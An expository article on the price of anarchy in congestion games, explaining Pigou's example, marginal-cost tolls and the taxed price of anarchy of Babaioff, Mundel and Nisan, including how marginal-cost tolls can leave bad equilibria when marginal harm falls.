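# The taxed price of anarchy: how far tolled congestion games fall short of the social optimum

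## What is the price of anarchy, and what is a toll meant to fix?

The price of anarchy, a concept from game theory and economics, measures how much a group loses when each member does what is individually best. It is the total cost to everyone in the worst stable outcome of those choices, divided by the lowest total cost a central planner could achieve by choosing for everyone. A value of 1 means that self-interest adds nothing to the total cost, and a value of 2 means that self-interest can double it. Researchers have studied the measure most closely in congestion games, where people choose among roads, network links or other shared resources that get worse with use.

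A toll is a charge for using such a resource. In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou described both the problem of selfish choices and the use of tolls to correct it. According to the short history in *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019), Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed the ratio in 1999, and Papadimitriou named it the price of anarchy in 2001. *Beyond Pigouvian Taxes* (Babaioff, Mundel and Nisan, 2021) combines the two ideas in the taxed price of anarchy, the worst ratio that remains under the best toll when the toll-setter does not know the demand.

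### Pigou's two roads

Most accounts start from an example that goes back to Pigou. *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) gives it in its simplest form. Two roads lead from one town to another, and a very large number of drivers, who together count as one unit of traffic, must each pick one. The first road is long but wide, and it costs each driver 1 (an hour, say, or the money value of an hour) however many take it. The second is short but narrow, and it costs each driver on it x when a fraction x of all drivers take it.

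The second road never costs more than 1, and it costs less than 1 if anyone takes the first. So drivers never have a reason to take the first road. They all take the second, x rises to 1, and each driver's cost is 1.

Suppose instead that a planner sends half the drivers down each road. Drivers on the first road still have a cost of 1, but those on the second now have a cost of 1/2. The average cost falls from 1 to 3/4, and nobody is worse off than in the selfish outcome. This is the best split, because when a fraction x of drivers takes the second road, the average cost is x·x + (1 − x)·1 = x² − x + 1, which is smallest at x = 1/2. The price of anarchy in this example is therefore 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

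Without intervention, the even split does not last. A driver on the first road, which takes time 1, can save 1/2 by switching to the second road, which takes 1/2. The switch delays everyone already on the second road. Each delay is minute, but half the population suffers it, so the total delay relative to the driver's weight is also 1/2. The even split is optimal because the driver's gain and the others' loss cancel exactly, but the driver considers only the gain. Economists call the ignored loss an externality, which is a harm or benefit to others that the person causing it does not take into account.

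A toll makes drivers take into account the harm they do to others. Charging 1/2 for the second road raises its cost to a driver to x + 1/2, which equals the first road's cost of 1 when x = 1/2. The second road costs more than the first if more than half the drivers use it and less if fewer do, so drivers switch roads until they are split evenly. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini, 2017) uses the same toll to show selfish drivers producing the split a planner would choose.

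### Equilibrium and social cost

The stable outcomes in the example are equilibria, which are patterns of use where no one gains by changing only their own choice. The standard version for road traffic is the Wardrop equilibrium, based on a condition Wardrop stated in 1952. For each origin and destination, all the routes people use cost the same, and no unused route costs less. The cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its roads, and where there are tolls, drivers compare cost plus toll.

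Each driver on a road carrying traffic x bears a cost l(x). The road's total cost is x·l(x), and the social cost of a traffic pattern is the sum of these totals over all roads. The price of anarchy of a game is the social cost of its worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. For a class of games, such as all road networks with a certain kind of cost function, it is the largest such ratio among the games in the class.

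Tolls influence drivers, but the social cost excludes toll payments because they are transfers. When a driver pays 1/2, someone else receives 1/2, whereas nobody gains the hour a driver loses in a queue. Babaioff and colleagues explain the exclusion by noting that the planner, who collects the tolls, is part of society.

In Pigou's example, the toll of 1/2 counts as an improvement only because of this convention. Under the toll, drivers on the second road spend 1/2 in time and 1/2 in money, and drivers on the first road spend 1 in time, so everyone's total cost is still 1, as it was without the toll. The whole gain is the toll revenue, which averages 1/4 per driver because half the drivers pay 1/2 each. If the authority returns it in equal shares to all drivers, whichever road they took, the refund does not affect anyone's choice and each driver's net cost is 3/4. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden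 (2005), in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, point out that leaving tolls out of the social cost is appropriate only when the money can go back to the users, directly or indirectly.

### Many small players or a few large ones

Pigou's drivers play a nonatomic game, which has a continuum of players, each too small to have a noticeable effect on traffic. An atomic game has finitely many players, each large enough to affect traffic. This difference changes the set of equilibria.

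Pigou's roads can also be used by just two drivers, each making up half the traffic. If both take the second road, each has a cost of 1, and neither gains by switching to the first road, which also costs 1. This is an equilibrium with an average cost of 1. But the even split is now an equilibrium too. The driver on the first road has a cost of 1 while the other has a cost of 1/2, but switching would fill the second road and raise its cost to 1, so the driver has nothing to gain. In the nonatomic game, a driver on the first road would switch, because a single negligible driver doesn't affect the second road's cost of 1/2. The two-driver game thus has one equilibrium with the optimal average cost of 3/4 and another with an average cost a third higher.

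The price of anarchy uses the worse equilibrium and is 4/3. The price of stability divides the social cost of the best equilibrium by that of the optimum, and here it is 1. The price of stability suits cases where someone can steer people into a good equilibrium, for instance by proposing it at the start, after which nobody has a reason to leave. The price of anarchy is a guarantee that holds at whichever equilibrium people reach. The best equilibrium in this example gets worse as the number of drivers grows. In the best equilibrium with n drivers, n − 1 take the second road, and the average cost is 1 − 1/n + 1/n². This is 0.91 for ten drivers and about 0.99 for a hundred, and it tends to the nonatomic value of 1.

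In nonatomic routing without tolls, the two measures are always equal. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten showed in 1956 that the Wardrop equilibria of a network are exactly the traffic patterns that minimise the sum, over all roads, of the area under each road's cost curve from zero to its current traffic. If costs never fall with use, this sum is convex, or bowl-shaped, so it has no separate low points and all equilibria have the same social cost. Tolls that vary with use can undo this property, so a tolled game may have bad equilibria alongside the good one.

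### How large the loss can be without tolls

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio across all nonatomic networks with affine costs, meaning costs of the form ax + b with nonnegative a and b. Roughgarden sets out a later, shorter proof for general cost functions, which takes only a few lines in the affine case. Let f be the traffic on a road at equilibrium and f* the traffic on it at the optimum.

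1. Freeze every road's cost at its equilibrium value l(f). Equilibrium traffic already uses the cheapest routes at those costs, so the optimal pattern cannot be cheaper: the sum of f·l(f) over all roads is at most the sum of f*·l(f).
2. On each road, f*·l(f) exceeds the true optimal cost f*·l(f*) by a·f*·(f − f*). This excess is largest when f* is half of f, where it equals a·f²/4, and that is at most a quarter of f·l(f).
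3. The equilibrium cost is therefore at most the optimal cost plus a quarter of the equilibrium cost. Three quarters of the equilibrium cost is at most the optimum, and the ratio is at most 4/3.

Steeper costs make matters worse. Let the second road cost x^p instead of x, for some power p. Selfish drivers still all take it and pay 1. The planner's total is x^(p+1) + 1 − x, which is smallest where (p + 1)·x^p = 1, and dividing 1 by that smallest total gives a ratio of

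1 / [1 − p·(p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p)].

| Power p | Share on second road at the optimum | Optimal average cost | Price of anarchy | Toll that produces the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1.333 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.577 | 0.615 | 1.626 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.630 | 0.528 | 1.896 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.669 | 0.465 | 2.151 | 0.800 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 0.055 | 18.3 | 0.990 |

Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, showed that when costs are polynomials of degree p with nonnegative coefficients, no network has a higher price of anarchy than these two-road examples. The ratio grows roughly like p divided by its natural logarithm, so it has no upper bound as the degree increases. This happens because, as in the last row of the table, the cost of a road with a very high power stays near zero until the road is almost full. Keeping fewer than one driver in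 twenty off that road would remove nearly all of the cost, but selfish drivers fill it anyway.

Degree 4 matters because transport planners commonly model delay with a fourth-power formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads. The figure of 2.151 is an upper bound, and the ratio for actual road networks can be far lower. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (Paul, Williams and colleagues, 2026) used this formula to compute the untolled ratio for eight real-world networks and found values between 1.014 and 1.094 at ordinary demand, a loss of roughly one to nine percent.

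All these values are for nonatomic games. *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) shows that the affine bound rises from 4/3 to 5/2 with finitely many drivers, and this bound is also tight.

### The marginal-cost toll

The toll of 1/2 in Pigou's example follows from a general rule. When a little more traffic joins a road, the road's total cost x·l(x) rises at the rate l(x) + x·l′(x), where l′(x) is the slope of the cost function. The first term is the newcomer's own travel time. The second is the delay the newcomer causes others, which is l′(x) for each of the x units of traffic on the road. The marginal-cost toll, also called a Pigouvian tax, charges the newcomer exactly x·l′(x). On Pigou's second road l′(x) is 1, so the toll at the even split is 1/2. The toll includes the factor x because a road's congestion harms only the people on it. If a harm falls on the whole population, users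 and non-users alike, the toll is l′(x).

A toll-setter can apply the formula in two ways. The first is to calculate the optimal traffic in advance and charge a fixed toll. This makes the optimum an equilibrium for any differentiable cost function, but the toll is right only if the demand forecast was correct. The second is to let the toll vary with the traffic according to the formula. On Pigou's second road, the toll would then be x, travel time plus toll would be 2x, and drivers would again stop joining at x = 1/2. The toll-setter would need to know how traffic slows the road and how many vehicles are on it, but wouldn't need a forecast.

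With the moving toll in force, a driver's travel time plus toll on each road equals the road's full marginal cost, l(x) + x·l′(x). In equilibrium every route in use has the same marginal cost and no unused route has a lower one, so shifting a small amount of traffic from one route to another cannot reduce the social cost. If x·l(x) is convex on every road, large shifts cannot reduce it either, because marginal cost never falls as traffic grows. As a planner moves more traffic, each further car adds at least as much cost on its new route as the car before it, and saves no more on its old one. Every tolled equilibrium is therefore optimal, and the price of anarchy is 1.

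Many cost functions meet the condition, including every convex one and some non-convex ones, such as log(1 + x). Roughgarden names smoothed step functions as the most notable exceptions. On a road where delay jumps once traffic passes some threshold and then levels off, marginal cost is high during the jump and lower beyond it. If tolls make drivers face that marginal cost, they may settle on a traffic pattern that a large shift would improve but no small shift would. The following sections do not assume convexity.

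## What does the taxed price of anarchy measure, and how does it differ from the untaxed one?

Babaioff and colleagues define the taxed price of anarchy for a game with a single shared resource, which each person either uses or does without. In their main example, everyone travels along the same road from one town to another, some by car and some by bus. More cars slow down both the cars and the bus. The three authors assume that the bus itself adds no congestion, though they admit this is not very realistic. The bus is also less convenient than a car, by an amount that differs from person to person.

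### The model

The population is a continuum with total mass 1, and a fraction x of it drives. The externality function l(x) is the harm, measured in money, that each person bears at that level of use. For driving, this harm is the cost of travel time. The function is continuous and never decreases as x rises, and its slope l′(x) is the marginal externality.

People differ only in what they lose by not using the resource. If we line them up from the largest loss to the smallest, α(x) is the loss of the person at position x. This alternative-cost function is never negative, and because of the ordering it never rises with x. It describes demand. If α is high over a long stretch of the line, many people badly want to drive. The toll that each driver pays when a fraction x drives is t(x). It may rise, fall or jump as use changes, but everyone who drives at the same time pays the same amount.

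The person at position i therefore has a cost of l(x) + t(x) by car and l(x) + α(i) by bus. The harm l(x) appears in both sums and cancels when the person compares them. People drive if the bus would cost them more in inconvenience than the toll costs in money, and take the bus if it would cost them less. A usage level x is an equilibrium exactly when

α(x⁻) ≥ t(x) ≥ α(x⁺).

Here α(x⁻) is the loss of the people just before position x, who are the least eager drivers, and α(x⁺) is the loss of the people just after it, who are the least eager bus riders. The left inequality means that no driver would gain by taking the bus, and the right one means that no bus rider would gain by driving. At x = 0 there are no drivers, so only the right inequality applies, and at x = 1 only the left one does. If α and t are continuous, an equilibrium strictly between x = 0 and x = 1 is a point where α(x) = t(x).

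The social cost adds up the harm to everyone and the losses of those who do not drive:

SC(x) = l(x) + ∫ α(z) dz, with the integral running from x to 1.

The total harm is l(x), not x·l(x), because the whole population, which has mass 1, bears it. The social cost excludes toll payments, as in the routing games above. One more driver adds l′(x) to the total harm and avoids a loss of α(x), so the social cost changes at the rate l′(x) − α(x). The marginal-cost toll in this game is therefore l′(x).

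### A harm that people cannot avoid by staying away

In an ordinary routing game, congestion partly limits itself even without a toll, because drivers can escape the delay on a crowded road by leaving it. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026) has a game of this kind, in which people may choose not to travel and only those who travel bear the congestion. Suppose that the values people place on a trip are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that delay reduces each traveller's benefit by x when a fraction x travels. Without a toll, half of them travel, because the person who values the trip at 1/2 loses exactly that much to delay. The socially optimal share is one third, so selfish choices lead too many people to travel, though still well short of everyone.

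If the same people face the same delay in the model of Babaioff and colleagues, with alternative cost α(x) = 1 − x, the delay no longer discourages driving, because people who don't drive suffer it too. Without a toll everybody drives, since almost everyone loses something by not driving, and the social cost is 1. It would be best if nobody drove, which would reduce the social cost to 1/2, the average inconvenience of the bus.

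The model thus fits pollution at least as well as traffic. A person who gives up a car still breathes other cars' exhaust, and the change makes no noticeable difference to their own lungs. A pollution model in Sandholm (2004), *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation*, has a similar structure. Firms choose how much to produce, outsiders bear the environmental cost, and the planner charges each firm the marginal environmental cost of every unit. Without the charge, pollution does not affect what the firms choose.

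### The loss without a toll

With a toll of zero, an outcome is an equilibrium if everyone who would lose anything by not using the resource uses it. Full use, x = 1, is therefore always an equilibrium. Any other equilibrium leaves out only people whose alternative cost is zero, who can either join or stay away. Their joining can only add harm, so full use is the worst equilibrium, with a social cost of l(1).

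How bad this is depends on demand. The table compares the cost of full use with the optimum for five alternative-cost functions, using the simplest externality function, l(x) = x.

| Alternative cost α(x) | Best share of users | Optimal social cost | Social cost without a toll | Price of anarchy without a toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2(1 − x) | 1/2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.33 |
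| 1 − x | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 for everyone | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.01 for everyone | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

In the fourth row, each person gains 0.1 by using the resource, and together they end up with a harm of 1. If nobody used it, each would lose only 0.1. The ratio grows without bound as the private gain shrinks, so the untolled price of anarchy for l(x) = x, taken over all demands, is infinite. The affine bound of 4/3 from routing games does not carry over, because its proof assumes that drivers experience the delay on the road they choose.

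A constant toll of 1 makes the outcome in every row of the table socially optimal. In the fourth row, driving would cost 1 and save only 0.1, so nobody drives and the social cost falls to 0.1. In the second row, exactly the first half of the line would lose more than 1 by not driving, so that half drives, which is the optimal share. The toll also works for every other demand, because each user adds harm at the constant rate of 1 and the toll keeps out exactly those who gain less than that.

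For a general externality function, the worst untolled ratio is l(1)/l(0). The worst equilibrium costs l(1) whatever the demand. The optimum costs at least l(0), because harm never falls below its value at zero use and alternative costs are never negative. The ratio is therefore at most l(1)/l(0). To see that it can approach this bound, suppose everyone's alternative cost is a tiny amount ε. Everyone uses the resource, but if nobody did, the cost would be only l(0) + ε. As ε shrinks, the ratio tends to l(1)/l(0). If l(0) is zero and l(1) is not, the ratio is infinite, even if l is linear.

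The untolled measure thus depends on only two numbers, the harm at full use and the harm at no use. It is infinite for l(x) = x, 2 for l(x) = 1 + x and 10/9 for l(x) = 9 + x. These three functions have the same slope and pose the same tolling problem, which a toll of 1 solves in each case. They differ only in a background harm that no one can influence, such as the time the trip takes on an empty road. This harm adds the same amount to the cost of the equilibrium and of the optimum, which brings their ratio closer to 1.

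### The definition

Write PoA(l, α, t) for the price of anarchy of the game with externality function l, alternative-cost function α and toll t. Babaioff and colleagues then define

TPoA(l) = inf over t of sup over α of PoA(l, α, t).

The infimum (inf) and supremum (sup) are the smallest and largest values that can be reached or approached arbitrarily closely. The formula describes a game in which the toll-setter, who knows l, first announces a toll function t. An opponent who knows both l and t then picks the demand α for which that toll does worst, and the people settle in the worst equilibrium that t and α allow. The taxed price of anarchy is the lowest ratio that the toll-setter can guarantee or come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing.

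For l(x) = x, suppose the toll-setter considers only constant tolls and tries 0.5. If everyone's alternative cost is slightly above 0.5, everyone pays the toll and uses the resource at a social cost of 1, when abstaining would have cost little more than 0.5. The ratio is almost 2. A toll of 2 is too high. If everyone's alternative cost is slightly below 2, nobody uses the resource and the social cost is almost 2, when full use would have cost 1. A constant toll c has a worst ratio of c or 1/c, whichever is larger. Setting c = 1 therefore brings the worst ratio down to 1, from infinity without a toll. No toll can do better, so TPoA(l) = 1.

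The taxed price of anarchy deliberately assumes that people reach the worst equilibrium, since a toll may leave bad equilibria alongside the optimum. *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) likewise defines a toll as optimal only if every equilibrium under it minimises the social cost. For a single game, this is the same as a price of anarchy of 1 under the toll.

The toll-setter can choose a toll of zero, so the taxed price of anarchy never exceeds the worst untolled ratio, l(1)/l(0). It is therefore finite for any single externality function with some harm at zero use. This bound can be extremely loose, as l(x) = x shows. The definition allows any toll function, not only the marginal-cost toll.

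For a family of externality functions, such as all convex ones, the taxed price of anarchy is the supremum of TPoA(l) over the members l of the family. The toll-setter still learns which member applies before choosing the toll. This matters even for the family of straight lines l(x) = kx with k > 0. A constant toll of k gives each line a taxed price of anarchy of 1, so the family's value is also 1. If the toll-setter had to use a toll of 1 for every line, the worst ratio would be the larger of k and 1/k, which is unbounded across the family. The measure therefore assumes that the toll-setter knows the externality function exactly. It is 1 for some families of externality functions, finite but larger for others, and infinite for the family of all non-decreasing functions.

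### What the toll-setter loses by not knowing demand

If the opponent had to move first, so that the toll-setter knew α before setting the toll, the loss would vanish for every externality function. Let x* be an optimal share of users. The toll-setter picks a price between α(x*⁻) and α(x*⁺), charges exactly that price when use is at x*, and makes the toll rise strictly with use on both sides of it. Below x*, the toll is lower than what the next person in line would lose by staying away, so more people join. Above x*, it is higher than what the last user would lose by leaving, so people leave. The only equilibrium is x*, and the price of anarchy is 1. (If the last users at x* would lose nothing by leaving, the toll can be zero up to x* and rise from there. Any other equilibrium is then optimal too.)

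The whole loss therefore comes from the toll-setter's ignorance of demand. In symbols, inf over t of sup over α can exceed 1, while sup over α of inf over t is always 1. The latter holds for an externality function of any shape, including the steps and plateaus that cause trouble for marginal-cost tolls, because setting the tailored toll requires only the location of the optimum and the right price there, and the toll does not have to follow l′ anywhere.

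A tailored toll can do badly when demand differs from the forecast. Suppose l(x) = x² and the toll-setter believes that everyone's alternative cost is 1. The optimum is then x = 1/2, where l′(x) = 2x = 1. The toll-setter keeps the toll near zero until use is just short of one half, sets it to 1 at one half, and raises it steeply to 10 just beyond. If the forecast is right, the outcome is optimal. If everyone's alternative cost is 0.1 instead, use still settles near one half, and the social cost is about 0.3, compared with less than 0.1 at the optimum of one user in twenty. If the alternative cost is 3, use again settles near one half, and the social cost is about 1.75, compared with 1 at full use. A toll of 2x, which follows the marginal externality, would produce the optimum in all three cases.

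The steep toll is almost a cap on use. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, point out that a legal limit on a harmful activity is equivalent to a charge of zero up to the limit and a prohibitive charge above it. As in the taxed price of anarchy, they assume that the state knows how much harm each level of the activity does, but not what it would cost people to cut back. Under these conditions they favour a charge that follows the marginal harm rather than any limit, since setting a limit requires a guess about demand. Their basic case also assumes that marginal harm rises with the level of the activity, which here means that l is convex.

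Their analysis of a single polluter shows why the number of users matters. If one firm causes all the harm and pays a total bill equal to that harm, it will minimise the sum of its own costs and the harm. The planner minimises the same sum, so the firm finds the optimum whatever the shape of the harm function. A continuum of users cannot do this, because each user faces only the current price t(x) and none can move x to a distant level where everyone would be better off.

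Sandholm makes the same informational assumptions for a large population. In his model, the planner knows the shared part of people's payoffs, which depends on what others do, but not their private preferences. The planner sets prices that depend only on current use. Sandholm proves that marginal-cost prices lead people to the optimum from any starting point if the total of the shared payoffs is a concave function of behaviour. In the model of Babaioff and colleagues, that total is −l(x), which is concave exactly when l is convex. Sandholm notes that without concavity, several stable equilibria may exist and no such guarantee is possible. The taxed price of anarchy measures how much people can lose in those cases.

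One objection to the taxed price of anarchy is that it assumes the toll function stays as announced, whereas real toll-setters learn. Kaplow and Shavell argue that a state can infer something about people's costs from how they respond to a charge, and adjust the charge over time. Observing one equilibrium would help little, since it reveals only that people near position x lose about t(x) by not using the resource, and the optimum may depend on the loss of people far along the line. If harm is not convex, a series of small corrections may also end at a local optimum that is not the best one overall, as Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge in a footnote about permit schemes. A toll-setter who tried very different tolls could learn more of α and do better than the worst case, if demand stayed the same in the meantime. Babaioff and colleagues instead want a toll that performs well even if preferences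 change arbitrarily after it is announced.

*Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga, 2012) introduces an "engineered price of anarchy" with a similar order of moves. A designer raises the cost functions of a network's links, and an adversary then chooses how much traffic arrives. That adversary controls only the amount of traffic, whereas the opponent in the taxed price of anarchy controls a whole function. The two ratios are not comparable, because in the engineered version only users bear the delay in the network and the added charges count as part of the cost.

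### Games without an equilibrium, and optima that cost nothing

Because a toll can jump, some combinations of toll and demand have no equilibrium. Suppose everyone's alternative cost is 0.5, and the toll is 0 while fewer than half the people use the resource and 1 otherwise. Everyone wants to join when use is below one half and to leave once it reaches one half. Babaioff and colleagues assign such a game a price of anarchy of 1. This is generous, because use would hover around one half whether or not that was a good level.

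A toll-setter cannot exploit the convention by eliminating equilibria, because no toll eliminates them for all demands. If everyone's alternative cost is exactly t(x) for some usage level x, they are all indifferent between using the resource and not using it, so x is an equilibrium. The opponent can therefore make any usage level an equilibrium, whatever the toll. If the toll is continuous, at least one equilibrium exists for every demand. In road networks, discontinuous charges can likewise rule out a Wardrop equilibrium, so Christodoulou and colleagues use a weaker notion of equilibrium and consider only charges for which such an equilibrium exists.

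When the optimum has a social cost of zero, the ratio would require dividing by zero, so by convention the price of anarchy is infinite unless every equilibrium also has zero cost, in which case it is 1. Suppose l(x) = x and everyone's alternative cost is zero. The optimum is that nobody uses the resource, which gives a social cost of zero. Without a toll, full use is also an equilibrium, because everyone is indifferent between using the resource and not using it, so the ratio is infinite. Any positive toll, however small, makes x = 0 the only equilibrium, because nobody pays for a benefit of zero, and the ratio is then 1. If the harm starts from zero, a toll-setter who wants a finite guarantee must therefore charge something at every level of use that does harm.

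### Why subsidies do not help

So far tolls have been zero or positive. A toll-setter might also consider a negative toll at some levels of use, paying people to use the resource, perhaps to move them out of a bad equilibrium with too few users. Babaioff and colleagues prove that this never helps if the toll is continuous. For every demand, replacing all the toll's negative values with zero either lowers the price of anarchy or leaves it unchanged.

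The proof shows that every equilibrium under the new toll has a counterpart under the old toll whose social cost is at least as high. Suppose x is an equilibrium under the new toll. If the old toll was not negative at x, the two tolls are equal there, so x was also an equilibrium under the old toll. If the old toll was negative at x, the new toll there is zero. People beyond position x stay away even though use is free, so their alternative cost must be zero. As use rises above x, the old toll either reaches zero at some level or stays negative up to full use. In the first case, that level is an equilibrium under the old toll because the remaining people are indifferent. In the second, full use is an equilibrium. The additional users in either equilibrium add harm and avoid no loss, so its social cost is at least as high as at x.

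At a price of zero, everyone who gains anything from the resource already uses it. A subsidy can only bring in more people who gain nothing from it, and they still harm everyone else.

Continuity matters because, by convention, a game without an equilibrium has a price of anarchy of 1, the best possible value. Suppose the toll is −1 below one half and +1 from one half upwards, and everyone's alternative cost is zero. The subsidy draws people in and the charge drives them out, so there is no equilibrium and the price of anarchy counts as 1. Replacing the subsidy with zero makes every level below one half an equilibrium, including harmful ones, and the ratio rises above 1 if l increases in that range. The subsidy gives a better ratio only because of the convention.

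## How can a toll set at marginal cost leave people in a bad equilibrium?

In the one-resource game of Babaioff and colleagues, the marginal-cost toll t(x) = l′(x) makes the optimum an equilibrium. Suppose x* is an optimal share of users and l′ is continuous there. A slightly smaller share would not reduce the social cost, so the people just before position x* must lose at least l′(x*) by staying away. A slightly larger share would not reduce it either, so the people just after x* lose at most l′(x*) by staying away. Therefore α(x*⁻) ≥ l′(x*) ≥ α(x*⁺), which is the equilibrium condition when the toll is l′.

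By the same reasoning, a usage level is also an equilibrium if no small change would improve on it, even when a large change would improve on it greatly.

On a graph of α and l′ against x, the equilibria lie where the two curves cross. The social cost at x is l(0), plus the area under l′ to the left of x, plus the area under α to the right of x. If l is convex, l′ never falls, and since α never rises, the curves meet at one point or along one flat stretch, so every equilibrium is optimal. If l′ falls over some range, it can drop back below α after rising above it, so the curves can cross several times. The social cost has a local minimum where α passes from above l′ to below it, and a local maximum where α passes from below l′ to above it.

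The marginal externality falls as the number of users grows if the first users do most of the damage. For example, the first motorboats on a quiet lake ruin the silence for everyone, and later boats add little further disturbance.

### A toll that keeps most people off the lake

Suppose everyone at the lake chooses between a motorboat and a rowing boat, and everyone hears the motors. The numbers come from an instance by Babaioff and colleagues, with the lower of its two slopes set to 0.1. The marginal externality l′ is 1 up to a usage level of 0.12 and 0.1 beyond it, and l(0) is zero. The keenest 6 percent of people would each lose 1.2 by rowing, and the rest would each lose 0.8.

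| Share using motorboats | Toll l′(x) | Harm l(x) | Losses of those who row | Social cost | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.824 | 0.824 | no |
| 0.06 | 1 | 0.060 | 0.752 | 0.812 | yes |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.120 | 0.704 | 0.824 | no |
| 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.158 | 0.400 | 0.558 | no |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.208 | 0 | 0.208 | yes |

At a usage level of 0.06, the toll is 1. The keen people pay it to avoid a loss of 1.2, while the others accept a loss of 0.8 instead. At full use, the toll is 0.1 and everyone pays it. Both outcomes are equilibria, but the social cost in the first is 0.812, about 3.9 times the optimum of 0.208 reached in the second.

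The toll of 1 at the bad equilibrium is correct for one more motorboat, which would add harm at a rate of 1 and save its owner only 0.8. But it overstates the harm that would result if everyone who rows switched together. They would add 0.148 in total and save themselves 0.752.

Without a toll, everyone would use a motorboat and the outcome would be optimal, so for this demand the marginal-cost toll cannot improve the outcome and can make it worse. With other demands, the outcome without a toll can be far from optimal.

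Babaioff and colleagues list 0.12 as a third equilibrium, but it fails their own condition, because the toll there is still 1 and the least keen users would lose only 0.8 by leaving. It qualifies if we fill in the toll's jump, so that the toll at 0.12 can take any value between 0.1 and 1, including 0.8. If l′ fell steeply but continuously from 1 to 0.1, the curves would cross during the fall and there would be a true equilibrium. But we shouldn't expect to observe it, because with slightly more users the toll would drop below 0.8 and everyone would join, and with slightly fewer it would rise above 0.8 and the less keen people would leave.

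### Which equilibrium people reach

Babaioff and colleagues simulated the instance with 1,000 agents to see where people end up. They chose some agents at random to start as users. Then, in each round, one random agent picked whichever option was cheaper at the current toll.

| Initial share of users | Final share of users |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 11.5% | 6% |
| 12.5% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% |

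Every run quickly reached an equilibrium. While use is below 12 percent, the toll is 1, so keen agents join when their turn comes and the others leave, which moves use towards 6 percent. Above 12 percent, the toll is 0.1, so everyone who gets a turn chooses to use the resource.

The outcome therefore depends on history. If everyone already has a motorboat when the toll begins, they all pay 0.1 and continue as before, so the toll does no damage. On a newly opened lake, motorboat use starts at zero and stops growing at 6 percent. A temporary interruption can have the same effect. If a fuel shortage keeps all motorboats off the water for a season, the toll starts at 1 the next season, and only the keenest 6 percent return. The social cost is then nearly four times as high as before the shortage, although demand is the same.

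### The worst ratio equals the slope ratio

How bad such an equilibrium can be depends on how much l′ varies. Let M be the largest value of l′ and m the smallest, with m above zero. The slope ratio is H = M/m, which is 10 at the lake. Babaioff and colleagues prove that the worst price of anarchy under the marginal-cost toll is exactly H, taken over all demands and all externality functions with a slope ratio of at most H.

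Comparing an equilibrium x̂ with an optimum x* shows that it cannot be higher. People positioned before both levels use the resource in either case, and people positioned after both stay away. They contribute the same amount to both social costs, as does l(0). Subtracting the same amount from the numerator and denominator of a ratio above 1 can only increase it, so it is enough to compare the costs that arise between x̂ and x*.

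- If x̂ is above x*, too many people use the resource. In the equilibrium, the extra users add harm at a rate of at most M. In the optimum, they stay away, and each loses at least α(x̂⁻), because α never rises. The equilibrium condition says that α(x̂⁻) is at least the toll l′(x̂), which is at least m. The ratio is therefore at most M/m = H.
- If x̂ is below x*, too few people use the resource. In the equilibrium, each of the missing users loses at most α(x̂⁺), which is at most the toll l′(x̂) and so at most M. In the optimum, they use the resource and add harm at a rate of at least m. The ratio is again at most H.

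Both cases compare the slope at one level of use with the slope at a higher level. A bad equilibrium can therefore arise only if the slope falls as use grows. If the slope l′ only rises, the same argument gives a ratio of 1.

An example shows that the ratio can come as close to H as we like. This is a slightly simplified version of the construction in Babaioff and colleagues. For a small number ε, let l′ be 1 up to ε and 1/H beyond it, with l(0) = 0. Let the alternative cost be 1 + ε for people up to position ε/2, and 1 − ε for everyone after them. At x = ε/2 the toll of 1 lies between the two alternative costs, so this is an equilibrium. Its social cost is

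SC(ε/2) = ε/2 + (1 − ε/2)(1 − ε) = 1 − ε + ε²/2.

Full use costs

SC(1) = ε + (1 − ε)/H.

As ε shrinks, the first cost tends to 1 and the second to 1/H, so their ratio tends to H. (The original proof takes the equilibrium at ε, which fails the equilibrium condition for the same reason as the point 0.12 above. The limit is the same.)

The steep part of l has to be very short for the ratio to come near H, as the values for this construction show:

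| Length of steep part, ε | H = 2 | H = 10 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.58 | 4.27 | 6.89 |
| 0.01 | 1.96 | 9.08 | 49.8 |
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 9.90 | 90.9 |

If the steep part is longer, the first users do so much harm that total harm is high even at the optimum. For a ratio near 100, the steep part must cover no more than the first thousandth of users, who must face a marginal externality a hundred times that of everyone else. Background harm brings this ratio closer to 1, as it does without a toll. If l(0) were 1 at the lake, the ratio would be 1.5 instead of 3.9.

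Since H can be any number, the marginal-cost toll's worst-case ratio has no finite bound over all non-decreasing externality functions. For a given H above 1, a well-chosen constant toll has a lower worst-case ratio than the marginal-cost toll.

### How common falling marginal harm is

Economists studied harms of this shape long before anyone defined the price of anarchy. One reason to expect them is that a victim's losses are often limited. Once factories have polluted a river enough to close the fishery downstream, for example, further pollution does the fishery no more harm. Its loss rises at first and then levels off, so it isn't convex over the whole range. Starrett (1972), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in the theory of externalities*, made this argument for firms in general, which can always limit their losses by shutting down. A strong enough externality can thus create several local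 optima for society, such as a clean river with a fishery and a dirty one with factories, and small adjustments at either one do not show which is better. *Externalities and fundamental nonconvexities* later linked the problem to harms that people produce, including pollution.

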